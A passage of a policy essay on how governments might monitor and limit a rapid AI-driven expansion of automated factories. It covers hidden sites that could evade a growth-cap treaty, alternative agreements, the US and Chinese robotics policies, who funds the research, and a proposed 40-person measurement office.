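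With existing methods, Binder's economy could double in about nine months at the fastest, and three months is faster than his central estimate for improved methods. A secret site would probably take longer than either to double, because it would have to make everything itself or smuggle it in, and 1 per cent of a country's industry might not include a chip plant or a large steelworks.

A secret site would also become very hard to hide long before it caught up with declared industry. A site that doubled every nine months would grow a hundredfold in five years. By then it would be as large as the whole declared industry was at signing, and would use as much electricity and give off as much heat, but it would have only about 3 per cent of declared capacity. The fastest-growing site in the table would catch up little more than two years after the treaty began, when it would be more than four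 times the size of the original declared industry. Satellites that measure heat would probably find either site, but they would have much less time to find the faster one.

A thorough first count could gain inspectors time by leaving less hidden at the start. In the model of a self-building sector in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a smaller starting investment delays growth without lowering its eventual rate. If the secret site began with 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, it would take ten years longer to catch up at nine months per doubling, but only 13 months longer at three months per doubling. The count would therefore protect well against a slow-growing site but very little against a fast-growing one.

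The site would gain less from smuggling than from growing faster. If it grew at the same rate as declared industry and also received stolen machines each year worth 0.5 per cent of declared capacity, its share would rise by only half a percentage point a year. The site could become dangerous well before it matched declared industry, because with a tenth of declared capacity it could make a great many drones if it made nothing else. If declared industry doubled every year and the site doubled every three months, the site would reach a tenth of declared capacity in 13 months.

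### Other kinds of agreement

States could leave growth unlimited and share the gains. The United States and China might each give the other a fifth of the shares in their automated companies, so that falling behind would not ruin either of them. Such a deal would not require counting robots. But the country that pulled ahead could cancel the other's shares, and by then the loser might be too weak to object. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, describes the problem as "a rising state cannot bind its future self" and proposes that powerful AI systems enforce the promises. Davidson's argument about copying suggests that trade would spread some of the gains without any agreement. Unlimited growth would still leave the land, the climate and the stock of convertible factories unprotected.

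Export controls need consent only from the countries that make the controlled goods. They could keep robots and chips from a rival for some years, but they do not restrain the countries that impose them. A bloc that used them to outgrow everyone else would give its rivals a strong reason to build their own supply chains, or to attack while they still could. Export controls are also vulnerable to lobbying. Davidson notes that Nvidia persuaded the American government to lift controls on its chips when far less money was at stake than there would be in an industrial explosion.

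The AI Futures Project's own alternative to Plan A is Plan S, a nearly complete pause of unspecified length. Major countries would ban AI research, and computer scientists would come to see it as biologists see human cloning. In the scenario, this slows AI progress at least tenfold. The reviewer doubts that a taboo would be enough and expects that governments would need intrusive, AI-assisted surveillance. People would also go without the growth and the dividend that make Plan A easier to accept. In the online discussion, one of the plan's authors at the AI Futures Project called Plan S "a serious proposal" that might even be better than Plan A. Another participant proposed a middle course, letting software improve while governments heavily restrict the supply of chips, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years.

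Most of these plans would halt AI, and would slow factory growth only as a consequence. Without AI that could run a steelworks, people would still have to staff it, and labour shortages would limit growth as they do now. If governments waited until such AI existed and then froze the factories, a hidden site that doubled yearly would need less than seven years to match them. A freeze would at least be simple to police, because inspectors who found a new automated factory would not have to check whether it had a permit.

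## Checking which institutions are preparing

A growth cap would require officials to know how many automated factories existed when it was signed, and most taxes, permits and pollution limits would require a similar count. Governments have assigned many people to promote the growth of robotics, and some to make individual robots safe. Hardly anyone, inside or outside government, has the job of preparing for robots and factories that double in number every year.

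The table covers six tasks. "Nobody known" means no law, plan or paper described here gives anyone the task at that speed. Governments may have done unpublished work, especially on weapons.

| Task | Public bodies with legal powers | Published work on yearly or near-yearly doubling | Who works on it at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring growth | US Commerce Department; China's National Bureau of Statistics | Binder's growth models | Binder, whose post is in biosecurity |
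| Ownership and distribution | Legislatures and finance ministries | The dividend in Plan A | AI Futures Project |
| Permits | US Environmental Protection Agency, states and counties; local governments in China | Forethought on slow institutions, without a procedure | Nobody known |
| Environmental totals | Environment ministries and agencies; European Commission | Binder on minerals, fuel and energy | Nobody known |
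| Weapons conversion | Defence ministries and export-control offices | Binder and Davidson, briefly | Nobody known |
| International limits | None | Plan A | AI Futures Project |

Five of the six tasks already belong to some agency, so a government could assign them without creating new bodies. The sixth, an agreement between states, would have to be negotiated from scratch.

### What the White House's economists wrote

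The White House's Council of Economic Advisers has considered full automation only in passing. Its *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) cites a 2001 paper by Robin Hanson for the point that AI able to do every human task would bring "absolutely explosive growth", which it puts at 45 per cent a year. At that rate, output would double every 22 months, close to Binder's case in which owners reinvest half of what they produce.

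The economists call the effects of AGI an important topic for further study, but "generally outside the scope" of their analysis, which deals with narrower AI. Their forecast therefore leaves out the effects of AGI, even though they note a page earlier that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aim to build AGI or something beyond it.

Their summary also understates the case they omit, full automation. They write that AI could raise GDP by between 1 per cent and more than 45 per cent. Most figures in that range are one-off gains over about a decade, but the top figure seems to be Hanson's yearly growth rate. An economy growing at 45 per cent a year would be 41 times as large after ten years. A note under their table explains the difference, but someone who read only the sentence giving the range could mistake full automation for the optimistic end of an ordinary forecast.

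Three months after the January paper, the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President, repeated both the 45 per cent and the exclusion. The chapter proposes that officials constantly monitor AI's effects by tracking AI investment, performance and adoption, along with productivity, which it acknowledges lags behind events. Those measures would show a boom in data centres long before they showed machine tools making more machine tools.

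### Plans for more robots

American robotics policy is mostly about imports. On 28 October 2026 President Trump signed Proclamation 11077 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. He accepted the Commerce Department's finding that imported robots and industrial machinery pose such a threat. The law firm Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) notes that nothing has changed for importers yet. Officials must first negotiate with trading partners and report back by about 26 April 2027, after which the president could impose tariffs or quotas.

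The Commerce Department found that the United States relies on imports for most types of robots and machinery, makes less than it uses, and leaves some of its factories underused, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026). The department valued domestic production of this equipment at about $86 billion in 2024. The proclamation also ties the sector to weapons, since the defence industry needs robots and machinery to raise production quickly (The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports*). Arms-control negotiators worry about civilian capacity that can be converted to weapons production, but the government treats that potential as a reason to build more.

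One possible remedy is a programme to encourage investment in American robot and machinery plants. *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (Legal 500, 2026) describes this as a possible shift towards open federal incentives for domestic production. The July ban on new foreign-made mobile robots also works partly as industrial policy, because exemptions depend on plans for American factories. Mintz reports that the Department of War has granted these exemptions in batches since September.

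China plans further ahead. Its 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, runs to 2030 and aims to move new technology from laboratories onto factory floors, according to China Daily's *China's five-year blueprint set to fast-track tech adoption on factory floor* (2026). Thousands of regional and industry plans must now follow it, as the president of the International Federation of Robotics notes in the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*.

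The plan singles out humanoid robots and their core components. Six Degrees of Robotics' *China Just Made Physical AI the Center of Its Economy* takes these components to be precision gears, screws, motors and sensors, and estimates that 35 to 45 per cent of China's high-value robot parts come from Japan. A country that made all these parts itself would be closer to a self-replicating industry, whether or not its planners intended this.

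In June, Beijing also required local governments and state-owned firms to test and deploy humanoid robots within the year (Tian, *From dance to factory floor*, 2026). The campaign aims for the capacity to deploy about 10,000 of them (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

China's industry ministry says that manufacturers made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and will make over 100,000 in the full year, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*. Market researchers counted roughly 19,000 to 24,000 shipments worldwide in the same six months. Some of the difference may be robots that were made but not yet shipped, but a twofold gap is large, and negotiators of a treaty capping robot numbers would first have to agree on which count to use.

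The European Commission has similar hopes on a smaller scale. In its Apply AI strategy of October 2025, it lists robotics among the industries where it wants companies to adopt AI faster.

### Plans for the consequences

China has also written the most rules about what robots may do. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in DigiChina's *Forum* that outsiders who attribute China's technology to subsidies alone overlook the prominence of regulation in the plan's chapter on emerging industries. In December 2026 the industry ministry published a schedule that allows 18 months to write nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026). The standards will cover electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, data protection and ethics.

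The ethics standard would bar robots from encouraging emotional dependence and require a button that switches off their emotional mode. Under separate guidelines from the science ministry, developers should ensure that a person can always interrupt a robot or take over from it (Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026)). These rules are sensible for robots that work around people, but they have little to do with a steel district where a million robots would work with no people present.

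Two Chinese measures could matter more in an industrial explosion. The proposed ethics standard would give every humanoid a unique, tamper-proof identifier, which is roughly what an inspector would need to count them. From 29 December, companies will need a licence to export certain legged robots and some joints and software, because armies could use them for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. An August draft also calls for standards for assessing humanoids' social impact, but nobody has published the method yet.

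Flanders-China's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence* reports that China's draft plan called for a 17 per cent cut in carbon emitted per unit of GDP, which would not cap total emissions. If the economy doubled every year for five years, China could meet that target and still emit about 27 times as much carbon as before. The draft also counts employment among its measures of people's welfare, so officials would at least notice if factories stopped needing workers.

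The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 applies from January 2027 and sets safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before they sell a machine. It covers machines whose behaviour changes as they learn, which older law was not written for. But its requirements apply to each design separately and do not limit how many machines of an approved design a manufacturer can sell.

The US body with the broadest mandate is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office (ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026)). Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI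 Jay Clayton*, also lists the vice president and the treasury secretary as leaders.

Trump's announcement compares AI with the Industrial Revolution but mentions neither robots nor factories. Its list of people to consult includes consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, but not manufacturers. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, and it could easily include a chapter on physical production. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", so such a chapter might well be about building faster.

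After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a way to report AI incidents. Diplomats could use the dialogue to discuss a cap on factories. They would need to bring trade, energy and defence officials, because the people who understand runaway AI systems don't know how many gearboxes a country makes.

### Who does the research

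Forethought has published the most on the industrial explosion itself. Besides Davidson and Hadshar's note and Davidson's essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, it has made several podcast episodes. One episode discusses whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth, and how that might shape a bargain between the two countries.

The most detailed growth model comes from Binder, a senior researcher on Coefficient Giving's biosecurity and pandemic team, which doesn't study growth. He has a doctorate in physics, according to Moorhouse's introduction. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

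RAND's centre for the geopolitics of AGI produced Sytsma's model of decisive economic advantage. RAND does much of its work for government clients, but its own staff began this project. Sytsma lists gifts from Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and others as part of the funding, and RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. Sytsma took the model's figures for self-improving AI from existing research on software, including work by Davidson, and for hardware used the time companies need to build chip plants and data centres.

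Epoch AI produced the estimates of how fast people could scale up robot production. It has received grants from Open Philanthropy and done paid work for AI companies, including a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded. The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, is a nonprofit funded by donations and grants.

Coefficient Giving has therefore paid for at least some of the work at three of these five organisations. A minister who heard the same warning from all three would not be hearing three independent judgements. The shared funding does not make the results wrong, though, and Epoch's count of gearboxes does not depend on Binder's input-output tables. The work also relies on a funder that could lose interest and on a few people who mostly work on other things.

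### Testing the 1 per cent

The claim that the industrial explosion gets about 1 per cent as much attention as the intelligence explosion is weakly supported. It appears in Forethought's list of topics for the January 2026 episode, in a question about why the share is so low, and the list doesn't explain how anyone measured it.

The one per cent figure can be roughly checked. Five people stand out for writing or speaking repeatedly about the industrial explosion: Binder, Davidson, Hadshar, MacAskill and Moorhouse. If each spends a quarter of their working time on it, which is a guess, they add up to 1.25 full-time researchers. The one per cent figure would then imply that about 125 people work full-time on the intelligence explosion.

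Whether that is right depends on whom you count. If 20 people study how AI research might speed itself up, the industrial explosion gets about 6 per cent as much attention. Compared with everyone who works on AI safety, probably more than a thousand people, it gets about 0.1 per cent. The published figure lies between the two, so it is reasonable but only a guess. Forethought also has a reason to see neglect, since MacAskill's research, as he told 80,000 Hours, looks for important challenges that others are neglecting.

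The ratio means little for government economists, because the Council of Economic Advisers put both explosions outside its scope in the same paragraph. Robotics in general gets plenty of attention, and the Chinese robotics industry alone had revenue of more than 300 billion yuan (about $45 billion) in 2025, but there is little work on how to govern the growth.

### The case for preparing now

Rules take years to write, even when nobody is trying to delay them. The table shows how much an industry would grow during three recent procedures if it doubled every year.

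| Procedure | Time | Growth in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing China's nine humanoid standards | 18 months | 2.8 times |
| American case on robot imports, from investigation to the report on talks | About 19 months | 3 times |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from proposal to application | 5 years 9 months | 54 times |

None of these procedures was unusually slow. Two of the three ended, or will end, without settling anything about ownership, total pollution or weapons, and the third may produce only a tariff.

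Early action would also have more effect, at least in Sytsma's simulations. His strongest package of restrictions, which limited advanced chips, supply chains and construction, nearly always worked against a lead that came from reinvestment, even if the trailing bloc waited until it was fivefold behind. A medium version worked in 68 per cent of those cases and a weak one in 30 per cent, and both did noticeably worse the longer the bloc waited. So a government that could count on acting very forcefully might be able to wait, but one that expects to compromise should start sooner. When AI research was speeding itself up, acting early roughly doubled the strongest package's success rate, but only to about a quarter. The model leaves out robot factories, so these results are better evidence for the general point about timing than for any particular policy.

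A simpler reason to start collecting this data now is that nobody can collect it retroactively. An agency that first asked in 2030 how many human hours go into making a robot and its parts would have only one figure, and it would need at least another year to learn whether the hours were falling. By then, an industry that doubled yearly would be twice as large.

### The case for waiting

The industrial explosion may not happen. Acemoglu's forecast, the first on the Council's list, is that AI will add about 1 per cent to GDP over ten years. If he is right, officials who spend the decade on robot permits will have wasted their time. Even people who take the industrial explosion seriously expect several slow years at the start, and in Sytsma's work, leads took longer to become extreme when they came from reinvestment than from self-improving AI. That would leave some time to react.

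Rules written early tend to fit badly. The American ban on foreign-made mobile robots was meant to protect American industry, but it also affected some of that industry's most valuable plants. According to The Vanguard USA, the FCC had to grant Intel a one-year waiver within months of the ban so that the company could keep using and servicing automated vehicles in its American chip factories. China's draft standards define a humanoid by its human-like form, but most machines in an automated steelworks would probably look nothing like a person. An agency that wrote detailed rules now would have to guess the form of machines that engineers have not yet designed.

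AI may also do much of the regulatory work later. If it can run a factory, it can presumably draft a regulation, estimate the effects and read 10,000 public comments in an afternoon. A rule that takes a team three years today might take a week in 2032. This is a strong argument against writing the detailed rules now, but a poor one for delaying the laws that give an agency its powers. Legislators would still have to agree on those laws, and no AI system could supply data that nobody had collected.

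Preparation could also backfire, because publishing better growth estimates might start a race that they were meant to warn about. A government that read Binder's growth rates might try to reach them before its rivals. The Council of Economic Advisers already frames the subject as a race. It asks whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence" between countries, then lists what Trump is doing to keep the United States ahead. However, both governments are already racing to build robots, without a common count of how many exist.

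The arguments for waiting and for acting now mostly concern different measures. Waiting makes sense for technical standards, caps and other measures that would be hard to undo, but much less sense for measurement and legal powers, which require few resources and which a legislature could later abandon with little loss.

### A first office

In the United States, the Commerce Department is the natural place for a first office because it already contains the Census Bureau, which surveys companies, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the input-output tables. The October proclamation also directs the department to keep monitoring imports of robots and machinery. In China, the industry ministry could do the same job, and its existing identifiers for humanoids would help.

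The office would start with three of the measurements described earlier: monthly output in units, human hours across the supply chain, and the share of automated plants' new machinery made by other automated plants. The law would require companies to answer, as it does for the economic census. Much of this could begin as extra questions on existing surveys, because the Census Bureau started asking firms about their spending on robots in its survey for 2018.

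A staff of about 40 would be enough to start. The numbers are rough, but they show the scale:

- 15 statisticians to run a monthly survey of about 1,000 manufacturers
- 10 engineers to visit plants in pairs and check the answers, which at one visit a week for each pair would cover more than a fifth of the manufacturers every year
- 10 economists to update the input-output tables between the five-yearly censuses and estimate the current growth rate
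- five lawyers to draft the triggers and the powers that would follow from them

An office of 40 people would cost $10 million a year, at $250,000 a person including office space and travel. The United States makes $86 billion of robots and machinery a year, so the office would cost about a dollar for every $8,600 of equipment.

If the office cost $200 million over 20 years and its warnings could save a thousandth of American industry's output for one year, or about $2.6 billion, it would be worth having as long as the chance of needing it was above about 8 per cent. Anyone who thinks an industrial explosion is far less likely than that should oppose the office or settle for the extra survey questions.

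Its triggers could follow the two-level draft law discussed earlier, with a few changes. The legislature would approve funding for the lower level in advance, enough to double the staff, because an office that had to request a budget after the growth began would wait a year for it. At the higher level, the office would recommend limits, which would take effect only if the legislature voted for them. If neither level had been reached after ten years, the law would lapse unless legislators renewed it.
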